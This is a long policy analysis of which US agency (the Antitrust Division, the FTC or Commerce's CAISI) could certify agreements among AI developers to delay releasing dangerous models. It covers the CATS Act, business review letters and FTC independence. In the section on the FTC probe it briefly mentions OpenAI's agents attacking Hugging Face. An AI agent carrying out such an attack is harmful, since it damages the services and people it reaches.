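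The sponsors have mostly promoted the part of the bill that resembles the older law. Banks's press release describes shared threat information and defensive measures but doesn't mention delay. The House announcement, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, mentions both delay and the notice requirement. It also lists CAISI and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center among the bodies through which companies could coordinate, but the bill names neither. Supporters include Google, the only frontier developer on either announcement's list of supporters, and Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division. In her statement, Slater praised the bill for minimizing the competition risks of information sharing but did not address coordinated delay.

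### What happened in the defense bill

Latta's amendment was not guaranteed a vote, because the House Rules Committee chooses which amendments reach the floor. The committee left some out, including a proposal to restrict defense contractors' stock buybacks. Latta was sponsoring the standalone bill five weeks later, which weakly suggests that the amendment had not succeeded.

The record is clearer in the Senate. Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment on July 13, and the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", a routine step that leaves an amendment available for later action. The defense bill stalled the next day. A motion to limit debate on whether to take it up failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, and further attempts in late July also failed to bring the bill to the floor, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks,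 Shareholder Dividends*.

A later news report seems to contradict this. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold 2026) reported on September 17 that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The Senate had not taken up the bill, so they cannot have secured it by a floor vote. Most likely, negotiators had agreed to include it in a larger package, such as the manager's amendment, a collection of changes that a bill's leaders assemble before debate. According to a news item that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks republished on July 15, that amendment was due to carry three bills on AI chip exports, though much about the defense bill remained unsettled. An agreement of that kind can be dropped without a vote.

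In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass a final defense bill by the end of the year. The exemption could return in that bill, but the AI proposals covered in Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* concern chips and model safety, not antitrust. The exemption's prospects as a standalone bill look no better. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed that by late August the House had only referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not act before the current session ends in early January 2027, the CATS Act will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

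### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The CATS Act will have influential supporters in the next House. Whitesides will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who cosponsored the bill. But many incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies, which may make it awkward to support an exemption for the largest AI developers.

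The Democrats' majorities are also too small to legislate alone. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills and 11 to override a veto. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. An exemption relaxes a rule, so that remark leaves his view of the CATS Act unclear, but according to the headline of Koenig's October report, his administration called the companies' broader request "moat-digging".

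No bill in Congress appears to require an agency to approve an agreement between AI developers before it begins. The proposals that give the government a more active role cover models rather than agreements, and they favor the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks among the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts might have a role if the government wanted to block a model's release. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act, a separate AI safety bill,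 also relies on Commerce.

If Congress adds certification, the choice of agency may depend on which committee writes the bill. House leaders sent the CATS Act to the Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law, while Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special AI panel as of October, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants a joint panel of both chambers to develop broader AI proposals while the existing committees handle near-term bills. Under that arrangement, a bill as ready as the CATS Act would probably stay with the judiciary committees, and its drafters would have little reason to consider an agency other than the Justice Department.

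## Should the Justice Department certify?

The Antitrust Division is the obvious candidate because it already does part of the job. For decades it has told companies in advance whether it intends to challenge their plans, and the CATS Act would send notices of coordinated delays to its head. But those answers are about competition, and certifying a delay also requires judging how dangerous an AI model is.

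### What the Division would bring

The Division's lawyers and economists investigate cartels, which prepares them well to judge what customers and rivals would lose from a delay and whether safety was its real purpose. They can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which would help them identify a firm that gave up nothing by promising to wait.

The Division is also the only federal agency that can prosecute antitrust crimes. PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division* reports that in May 2026 it announced criminal charges against four container manufacturers and seven executives. Because executives can go to prison for the agreements they make, a developer's executives probably care more about the Division's view than about any other enforcer's. The Division can reassure them even without a new statute. According to the Department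 of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the Division has never brought a criminal case after telling companies that it did not intend to sue, provided that they had fully disclosed their plan.

This advantage would shrink if Congress wrote a true exemption, because a certificate from the Commerce Department would then stop a federal prosecution as well as one from the Division. The Division would still be the agency most likely to argue that a company had gone beyond its certificate, and companies would prefer to agree on the limits with the Division before they started.

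The Division also has less reason than a specialist regulator to please AI developers, because it polices competition in almost every industry and does not need the developers' goodwill for the rest of its work.

### How a business review letter works

The Antitrust Division's closest equivalent to certification is the business review letter. The Justice Department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions. Business review letters began with the "railroad release", a promise not to bring criminal charges, and the Division later extended the practice to mergers and other business plans. The current rule is 28 CFR 50.6.

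To get a business review letter for the example agreement, the three developers would write to the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Division. All three would have to join the request, because a letter covers only the companies that ask for it. They would also have to ask before they began, because the Division considers only proposed conduct. Developers who agreed over a weekend to hold back a dangerous model could not seek a letter for that delay afterward. The Division may refuse to consider the request.

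The developers would have to send the complete agreement, a description of any spoken understandings and all relevant background data. Joint ventures and information exchanges are two of the most common subjects of these requests, and the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists material that speeds up the Department's answer. For a joint venture, the list includes market shares, the ten largest customers, companies that could enter the market within a year or two, the members' relevant business plans from the previous two years, and any benefits of the venture. It has no entry for evidence about safety, but the Antitrust Division could request the developers' test results and repair plans, and it may investigate on its own.

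If companies supply everything on the list, the Division tries to answer within 60 to 90 days. The Department calls these targets, not deadlines, so the developers would have to apply well before any model crossed their threshold. The Division can work to a timetable when it chooses. In July 2026 it published a model timing agreement for merger investigations, which the Department of Justice (2026) described as part of an effort to speed up reviews.

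The Division may then state its enforcement intention, decline to take a position or respond in some other way. Under the rule, only a signed letter counts, so the meeting that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward offered frontier developers in September could not give them formal protection. Even a favorable letter describes the Division's intention only on the day it is signed, and the Division can still sue later if it decides that the public interest requires it.

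When the Division answers, it makes the request and its letter public, and it normally releases the supporting documents within 30 days. Companies can ask it to withhold material if they show good cause, and the rule allows further limits on disclosure in the national interest. Smaller developers could therefore read much of the plan and object to it, which they could not do with a secret notice under the CATS Act. But the three developers would need the Division's consent to keep the script of their test out of the public file.

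Applicants could withdraw the request at any time, but the Antitrust Division could keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose, including an investigation. A careful lawyer might hesitate to send years of internal planning documents to a criminal prosecutor in return for a letter with little legal force.

A letter does not stop the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs from suing, and states sometimes disagree with the Department. In 2026 the Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict, as Semafor reported. To turn the letter into a certificate, Congress would have to make it binding on courts and other enforcers, set a deadline and tell the Department how to weigh safety against competition.

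### What the Division has approved

The program has had little recent use. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reported that the Division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, but received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019. The program then went dormant under President Biden. In 2026 Dina Kallay, a senior Division official, gave companies an "open invitation" to ask for guidance again.

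The most relevant letter went to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research group, on October 2, 2000. EPRI wanted energy companies to share security practices, flaws in their equipment and, eventually, real-time reports of cyberattacks. It promised to admit any energy company on equal terms, ban discussion of prices and future plans, and recommend no supplier. Each company would decide for itself how much risk to accept and what to buy. In the letter, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Joel Klein, who then headed the Division, wrote that the Division was not inclined to sue and that the program might even help competition by lowering the cost of security.

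Klein relied on EPRI's description of the program and asked whether the exchange could restrict competition. He did not need to determine whether it would make the power grid safer. The example agreement would fail several of the conditions that reassured him, because the three developers would discuss future products, exclude everyone else, and give up their independent decisions about when to release.

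A second cybersecurity letter, dated October 2, 2014, approved TruSTAR, a platform on which members could report attacks anonymously and discuss remedies. Division staff concluded that such technical data was unlikely to help competitors coordinate and that the platform adequately guarded against the sharing of commercial secrets. Neither Klein's letter nor the TruSTAR entry in the Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews* gives the date of the request, so they do not show how long the applicants waited.

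The Division raised no objection in 19 of the 20 reviews from 2008 to 2015 that the digest covers. Companies with doubtful plans can withdraw them or never apply, so that rate does not make approval of a coordinated delay likely. The reviews are more useful as a guide to what the Division considers harmless.

| Year | Proposal | Answer | Difference from the example agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | EPRI: energy companies share security information | No present intention to sue | Companies kept control of their own security and purchasing |
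| 2009 | Reliance Network: regional trucking firms offer a national service and need consent to enter one another's territory | No present intention to sue | Members reported no more than 20% of any regional market and were unlikely to become rivals otherwise |
| 2012 | STARS Alliance: seven nuclear power companies share staff, equipment and safety practices | No present intention to sue | Most members sold in different areas, and any member could opt out of any activity |
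| 2013 | IPXI: an exchange for trading patent licenses | Division declined to state its intention | The exchange posed a different competition risk, but it was also new and its effects were hard to predict |
| 2014 | TruSTAR: members share reports of cyberattacks | No present intention to sue | Members did not restrict their products |

The trucking case helps the developers most, because the Division accepted a real restriction on competition. But it did so for small regional firms that together created a new national competitor, whereas three leading AI developers would be withholding products in a market where they already compete. IPXI may be a better guide to how the Division would respond. The Division acknowledged the exchange's possible benefits but found too many uncertainties to take a position, and it would probably find at least as many in the first agreement to delay AI models.

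### The 2014 statement and its possible update

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC extended the reasoning of Klein's letter from one program to companies in general. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, they considered the purpose of the sharing, the kind of information shared and the likely effect on competition. They also warned that antitrust concerns could arise if companies used an exchange as a cover to limit competition.

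Klein had given a similar warning in 1998, when manufacturers wanted to cooperate on the Year 2000 computer problem. The Division approved their exchange of technical solutions but said it would be concerned if they used the repair program to agree not to compete for particular business. That case resembles the AI debate in that companies faced a shared technical danger and had limited time to act. However, the manufacturers asked for permission to share repairs, and none of them had to hold back a product.

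The 2014 statement is also partly outdated, because the agencies based its analysis on their 2000 guidelines for collaboration among competitors, which are no longer in force. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible replacements on February 23, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

The update for AI threats that Woodward discussed in September was still under "reported consideration" in October, according to Mondaq. There is no sign that it had appeared by mid-November, when participants in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion were still debating whether companies needed clearer guidance. An update could settle doubts about sharing attack patterns or the signs of distillation. It would do little for a coordinated delay, which raises questions about development pace and release timing. According to Mondaq, the existing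 statement does not necessarily resolve those questions.

### The safety judgment and the prosecutor's role

The Division does not test AI models, and its past letters offer little sign that it could judge one. Klein did not have to decide how likely an attack on the power grid was. To certify the example agreement, his successor would have to choose between the expert who puts the chance of an attack at 2% and the one who puts it at 10%. The developers would hold the best evidence, and the Division would have no independent way to check it.

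Certification would also limit the Division's ability to sue. The Division can now tell a company in a business review letter that it sees no case, and still sue if the plan turns out badly. A binding certificate would prevent that, at least until the Division revoked it. If the agreement then proved to be a cartel, the officials investigating it would also have to explain why their own office had approved it.

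The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Division already does more than prosecute. E. Thomas Sullivan's *The Antitrust Division as a Regulatory Agency* discusses business review letters, alongside merger guidelines and advance notice of mergers, as part of the Division's role as an economic regulator. The Division has approved hundreds of plans while continuing to prosecute cartels. But in those cases it applied competition law and did not weigh safety against it.

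### Who runs the Division

The Division has had three leaders in 2026. Gail Slater left after less than a year as its head, with lobbyists reportedly involved in her removal, and Omeed Assefi replaced her as acting head. In late June, Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, who already supervised the Division, took direct control. Koenig (2026), in *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, reported that he did so without a formal announcement, White House action or consultation with the Senate. On November 10, CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* described him as the Division's de facto leader, and the Senate had not confirmed a successor to Slater.

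If Congress gave the certifying power to the Assistant Attorney General alone, a plaintiff could try to invalidate a certificate Woodward signed while that office was vacant. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, a decision that a statute reserves to a vacant Senate-confirmed office has no legal force if someone without a valid temporary appointment makes it. Congress could avoid this risk by giving the power to the Attorney General, who can delegate it.

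In an October address, Woodward also urged some of the Division's lawyers to take temporary posts in the National Fraud Enforcement Division, which the Department created earlier in 2026. CBS News gave no headcount, so it is unclear how many accepted or how far staffing has fallen. Even a modest loss would matter if Congress gave the Division a new task with a short deadline.

The president can dismiss the Division's head at any time and for any reason, so a developer has little assurance that an official who defied the White House would keep the job. CBS News also reported that Woodward has repeatedly intervened in pending criminal cases against companies. These interventions suggest that developers would see him, rather than the lawyers reviewing their application, as the person to persuade, though they don't show that he would approve a bad AI agreement or refuse a good one.

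### Advice, standards and staff recommendations

Congress could make up for the Division's lack of technical knowledge by requiring outside advice. CAISI or another testing body could report on what a model can do, whether its safeguards work and what the developers could repair in 90 days, while the Division examined the harm to competition. This would fill much of the gap without a second testing laboratory, but it would not settle what to do if the testers were worried and the economists expected large losses. The testers would be the real certifiers if the Division always followed their advice, and their report might have little effect if the Division could ignore it without explanation.

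A published standard would help with that conflict, and the Division has followed one before. In 2008 it accepted a joint venture among commercial insurers, and in 2012 a joint purchasing plan by the STARS nuclear companies, partly because each group fell below the 20% market-share threshold in the 2000 guidelines. A standard for AI delays could require a listed security risk, a fixed end date, a test open to outside developers and a ban on the parties using withheld models in their own products. Rejected applicants and excluded rivals could then point to the specific requirement they believed the Division had misapplied.

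The standard would need to be in the statute or a formal regulation. The 20% threshold disappeared when the 2000 guidelines were withdrawn, a decision that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson later said was "made entirely out of spite and resentment", according to AI Central. A standard that the next administration could cancel as easily would be of little use to developers planning a long-term testing scheme.

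Congress could also require the Division's career lawyers and economists to write a recommendation, and require its head to give written reasons for rejecting it. Woodward would probably resist any stronger rule. *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* (Perlman, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. A duty to explain would not require deference, since the head would still make the decision. It would give Congress or a court a record to examine, though the Division might have to keep parts of it secret to protect model details. The record's quality would depend on the staff who write the recommendation, and a head who can reassign lawyers to fraud cases can also choose those staff.

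## Should the Federal Trade Commission certify?

For most of the past century, Congress gave decisions to commissions when it wanted to insulate them from the president, and the FTC was the best-known example. Because the FTC also shares civil enforcement of antitrust law with the Justice Department, it would once have seemed the natural agency to issue a certificate meant to survive a change of president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the legal protection that had insulated the FTC from the president. The case for choosing the FTC now rests on its knowledge of the AI industry and on what remains of its structure.

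### A commission built to outlast presidents

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and put five commissioners in charge. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. The terms are staggered, so a new president normally inherits most of the members. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and the president picks the chair from among the five. The design also included removal protection, which allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

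Suppose the three developers in the example agreement sought approval in 2027 for a three-year testing scheme. A new president will take office in January 2029. Under the original design, most of the commissioners who approved the scheme would still be in office, and the new president could not dismiss them for that decision. The two commissioners from the other party would also have seen the confidential file. If they thought the agreement was a cartel, they could publish a dissent, which might be the only warning smaller developers received. Weil, a law firm, suggests that removal protection may have given such commissioners a voice, but adds that the White House had significant influence over the FTC's priorities even then.

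### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

Removal protection faced its first major test when President Franklin Roosevelt fired FTC commissioner William Humphrey, a Hoover appointee, two years into Humphrey's term without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because it mainly helped Congress by conducting studies and the courts by hearing cases. Courts then applied the ruling broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

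President Trump challenged this arrangement in February 2025 with an executive order that, according to Engadget's *Trump now has full control of the FTC*, sought more control over independent agencies in the name of accountability. The order required agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review and barred their staff from taking legal positions that contradict the president's or the Attorney General's. Under such an order, the Attorney General could decide what a certification statute means even if Congress had assigned certification to the FTC.

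On March 18, 2025, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. In September the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*).

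On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants executive power to a single president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, and they do so only if the president can dismiss them. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges their conduct, and sues in federal court.

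Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The majority, citing a 2001 article by Kagan, replied that insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics, because Congress gains the influence that the president loses. That reply has some force for AI certificates, because a member of Congress with a developer's headquarters in the district could pressure a protected commission through its budget.

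The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, which follows an older tradition of national banks, may keep its removal protection. It also distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to enforce the law. A certifying agency would apply a statute to particular companies and take away other people's right to sue them, which goes beyond investigating and informing. Congress therefore probably could not restore the commissioners' removal protection just for AI certificates.

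### Two commissioners out of five

The seven-year terms and the party limit are still law, but only two of the five seats are filled. Ferguson, the chairman, and Mark Meador are both Republicans. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left in November 2025 to become a federal prosecutor in Utah. According to Mondaq's *FTC Down To Two Commissioners*, the statute lets the remaining members use all of the Commission's powers, so two people could approve or refuse the example agreement.

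Trump has nominated a third Republican, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, and senators on the Commerce Committee questioned him on December 1, 2026 (The National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*). If the Senate confirms him, the party limit will stop Trump from adding a fourth, but nothing obliges the president to nominate a Democrat. Senator Ted Cruz made this point about the Federal Communications Commission, which has the same limit, when Democrats complained that its Republican nominee had no Democratic counterpart. The Democratic Senate that takes office in January 2027 could refuse to confirm Republicans until the president also nominates Democrats, but it could not stop him from firing those Democrats afterward.

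The one remaining difference from the Antitrust Division is that the law letting a president install temporary leaders in a department does not cover members of commissions like the FTC. A president can remove commissioners on his own but needs the Senate to confirm replacements. If both sitting commissioners opposed an agreement he favored, he would have to persuade them to change their votes or get replacements confirmed. At the Justice Department, he could have an acting official approve it.

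The commissioners' independence in practice is harder to judge. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Ferguson said that White House officials had not asked him to take up or drop cases. He had discussed policy questions with presidential advisers, and he declined to say whether he had talked with Trump. He and Meador said they would accept dismissal by a future Democratic president (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*). The FTC's announcement of the testimony described the agency's work as support for the administration's agenda (reproduced in EIN Presswire, *FTC Testifies Before Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*).

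None of this proves that the White House decides individual cases, but commissioners who regard presidential direction as proper are unlikely to resist it over an AI certificate. Koenig (2026), in *A Single-Party FTC May Make Complaint OKs Easier, At A Cost*, noted that a one-party commission also loses the moderating influence of having to win support across parties. In practice, the three developers would lose a dissenting commissioner who has read the file.

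### What the FTC knows about AI

The FTC knows the business side of the AI industry unusually well. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the staff report, published a year later, the cloud companies had obtained shares of their partners' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted on decisions, and the developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it costly for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them.

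That knowledge would help the FTC identify who gains from a coordinated delay. A cloud company might lose sales when its partner postpones a model but earn more by renting the idle computing capacity to others. Section 6(b) would also let the FTC collect evidence from developers outside the agreement. The main drawback is time, since the partnerships study took a year and the example agreement lasts 90 days. The FTC would need a standing study of the industry to consult when an application arrived.

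Meador would probably favor such a study in principle. In a September speech, he called for greater use of section 6 and claimed that FTC investigations and studies had helped produce at least 15 acts of Congress between 1918 and 1998 (Keith 2026, *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). But he wanted studies of competition and did not propose that the FTC measure the dangers of AI models.

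The FTC's technical staff could not easily test whether an unreleased model can break into a network, because their role is advisory and the agency has no laboratory for such tests. The FTC set up its Office of Technology in 2023 to advise investigators and commissioners. Engineers there can read a developer's test report critically and suggest what to ask next, which is more than an antitrust lawyer could do alone.

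The FTC's consumer protection work does not fill the gap either. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false promises about how safe a product is. Ferguson said in August 2026 that its AI cases had concentrated on companies whose products fall short of their marketing. In the same conversation, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases. At that rate, about a dozen releases would fall within a 90-day delay, though the example agreement would stop only those above its threshold. Given his view of the market, Ferguson would probably consider any delay a serious drawback.

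### Advisory opinions and business review letters

Like the Antitrust Division, the FTC advises companies that ask about a plan before carrying it out. Under its rules, 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4, the commissioners may issue a formal opinion if a question is new or of significant public interest. The example agreement would meet both conditions. FTC staff answer more routine requests.

| | Justice Department business review letter | FTC commissioners' opinion | FTC staff opinion |
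|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the Antitrust Division | The commissioners | FTC staff |
| What happens if the agency changes its mind | It can sue | It can withdraw the opinion, but will not act against earlier conduct if the company disclosed everything, relied on the opinion in good faith and stops promptly | The Commission can withdraw the advice and sue |
| Protection from criminal charges | No guarantee, but the Division has never prosecuted after a favorable letter and full disclosure | None, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute | None |
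| Protection from state and private suits | None | None | None |

An opinion from the commissioners is somewhat stronger than a business review letter, because it lets the company withdraw safely if the FTC changes its mind. It also covers section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on "unfair methods of competition" that only the FTC can enforce. Meador wants to use section 5 against conduct that the older antitrust statutes may not reach, so the FTC's consent could become more valuable to developers.

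The developers might not get an answer. Under the FTC's rules, a request is ordinarily inappropriate if an agency is already investigating substantially the same conduct, or if an informed answer would require extensive investigation or testing. The example agreement would need such testing. Congress could order the FTC to answer, but it would have to fund the work that the current rules let the agency avoid.

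Much of the FTC staff's past antitrust advice concerned doctors who wanted to bargain jointly with insurers and argued that working together would improve care. This gave the staff a kind of experience that the Division's cybersecurity letters did not require. In 2002 the staff reviewed MedSouth, a group of Denver doctors that planned to share clinical data and follow common treatment standards. They said they would not recommend a challenge, and in 2007 they reviewed how the plan was working and left their advice in place.

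The staff had to judge whether the promised improvement was real and whether it required the joint bargaining. A certifier would ask similar questions about a delay, and the 2007 follow-up is a good model for checking whether an approved agreement has worked. But better care counted in the doctors' favor because it made their service more attractive to patients and insurers. Under *Professional Engineers*, protection from a cyberattack would not count in an agreement's favor that way unless Congress changed the rule.

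### Investigating the companies it certifies

In late September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the companies most likely to apply. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the industry-wide probe concerned the potential dangers of their technology to consumers. A source in CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* said the FTC planned to demand information, compel testimony from executives, and include METR in the probe.

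Accounts differ on when the investigation began. That source said Ferguson had opened it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. An FTC official told the New York Post that it had begun a few weeks before the end of September, while other reports said months. On October 1, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

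The probe could give a certifier much of what it needs, including incident reports, internal safety assessments and sworn answers about what executives knew. It would also make applying risky. To justify the example agreement, each developer would have to tell the FTC that its model could help criminals break into company networks and that its safeguards were not yet good enough. If a developer had told customers that its products were safe, the application could become evidence of deception. A careful lawyer would cut the most alarming findings, which are the ones the certifier would most need to see.

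Congress could forbid the FTC from using certification files in consumer protection cases. Investigators might then learn of a danger to the public and be unable to act on the document that revealed it. Separate teams would reduce this problem among the staff but not among the commissioners, who vote on both certifications and consumer protection cases. Mufarrige would go from running the bureau that enforces consumer protection law to voting on the companies under investigation.

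Approval could also weaken a later enforcement case. If the FTC had allowed the delay because of the developers' shared test, a company whose model passed the test and then caused harm would cite that decision in its defense. Ferguson has raised a related concern about the FTC's in-house trials, in which the Commission acts as both prosecutor and final judge. He is moving those cases to federal court and has argued that "no man ought to judge his own cause", according to The Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026). Although certification is not a trial, it would again have the Commission judge conduct that it may later have to prosecute.

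The Antitrust Division would face a similar conflict in a cartel case. The FTC's conflict is more immediate because the agency is already investigating the same dangers that the developers would cite to justify a delay.

### An unwilling certifier

Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an exemption could be useful in a certifier. An official who distrusted the developers would be more likely to ask for the release schedules and internal messages that might reveal a commercial motive. Smaller competitors would also trust that official's approval more than approval from someone who had campaigned for the exemption.

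But he appears to object to the idea of an exemption, which no single application could overcome. He told the Senate that the FTC must not become an "all-purpose AI regulator". According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, an unnamed FTC official also told the New York Post that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence and that the FTC was not using the probe to tell companies to stop. An agency with that outlook would have little enthusiasm for approving a slowdown.

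The harm an unwilling FTC could do would depend on what happened to applications it didn't answer. If each application needed FTC approval, the commissioners could end the program by doing nothing. If applications were approved automatically unless the FTC objected within, say, 30 days, the commissioners would have to act to stop an agreement, but an overworked agency might let a bad one through. Congress could instead require the FTC to decide by a fixed date and give written reasons, and let a court review the decision.

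A court would struggle to overturn a refusal based on a low estimate of the risk. In the break-even example, a commissioner who accepted the 2% estimate of the chance of an attack would refuse the agreement, and a judge would have no obvious reason to prefer the expert who said 10%. A skeptical commissioner could therefore reject most applications without making a clear legal error.

The safeguard is also weaker than it looks because it depends on who holds the office. Ferguson said at Georgetown that Trump would set AI policy for the federal government, according to The Indian Express. If the White House wanted a coordinated delay, Ferguson's doubts would protect competitors only while he was willing to act on them and kept his job. Khan was also unpersuaded that developers need an exemption, which suggests that some of this resistance belongs to the agency and would outlast him. The FTC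 would probably have refused most delays under either of them, but a president determined to approve one could still overcome that resistance with enough compliant commissioners.

### If Congress moved the FTC's antitrust work

Some members of Congress want to take antitrust enforcement away from the FTC. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, first proposed this in 2020 and introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *One Agency Act* (2025), in March 2025. The bill would transfer the FTC's antitrust staff, cases, files and funding to the Justice Department over up to about two years. The FTC could not open new antitrust matters once the transfer period began. It would keep its consumer protection work but lose the economists and lawyers best able to judge how a delay would affect competition.

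Lee's bill says that the agencies' overlapping powers waste money and create uncertainty. But The Legal 500 found that from 2000 to 2020 the agencies disagreed over which should handle a merger in no more than 5.5% of reported deals. Ferguson and Meador defend a separate FTC, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. But Lee has kept returning to the idea, so a developer seeking approval for a multi-year scheme could not ignore it.

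An FTC advisory opinion would lose most of its value if the Commission's antitrust authority moved to the Justice Department. The opinion is a promise about what the Commission will do, and the Justice Department never made that promise. A certificate could survive the move, because its force would come from the statute that created the exemption. Someone would still have to monitor the agreement, decide on extensions and revoke the certificate if the developers abused it.

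Judging by the One Agency Act, the Attorney General would probably inherit those jobs. The bill gives the Attorney General sole authority to enforce, change or cancel the FTC's existing consent decrees, which are binding settlements with companies. If Congress treated AI certificates the same way, developers that had chosen a commission to avoid depending on one official would end up depending on one. The Attorney General would also inherit a version of the FTC's study power, but only for questions about competition, and so could not use it to demand test results for safety reasons alone.

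Private plaintiffs normally have four years to sue for antitrust damages. A 90-day certificate would therefore have to protect the developers long after it expired, and possibly after the FTC had lost its antitrust role. Congress could state that revoking a certificate does not create liability for conduct it covered at the time, and could name the agency that would take over the records. The developers would need those records to prove in court that they had kept to the certificate's terms.

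## Should the Commerce Department certify?

Unlike either antitrust agency, the Commerce Department tests AI models before the public can use them and issues certificates that protect companies from antitrust suits. It has issued the certificates since the 1980s, but only for exports. Neither job is quite the one Congress would assign it. The testers can't compel anyone to cooperate, and Commerce can't issue an export certificate without the Attorney General's consent.

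### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that specializes in measurement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. According to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the new mission makes CAISI industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. This section uses the older initials,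 CAISI.

CAISI can test unreleased models because developers give it access. It had early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. They build on earlier ones that the center renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

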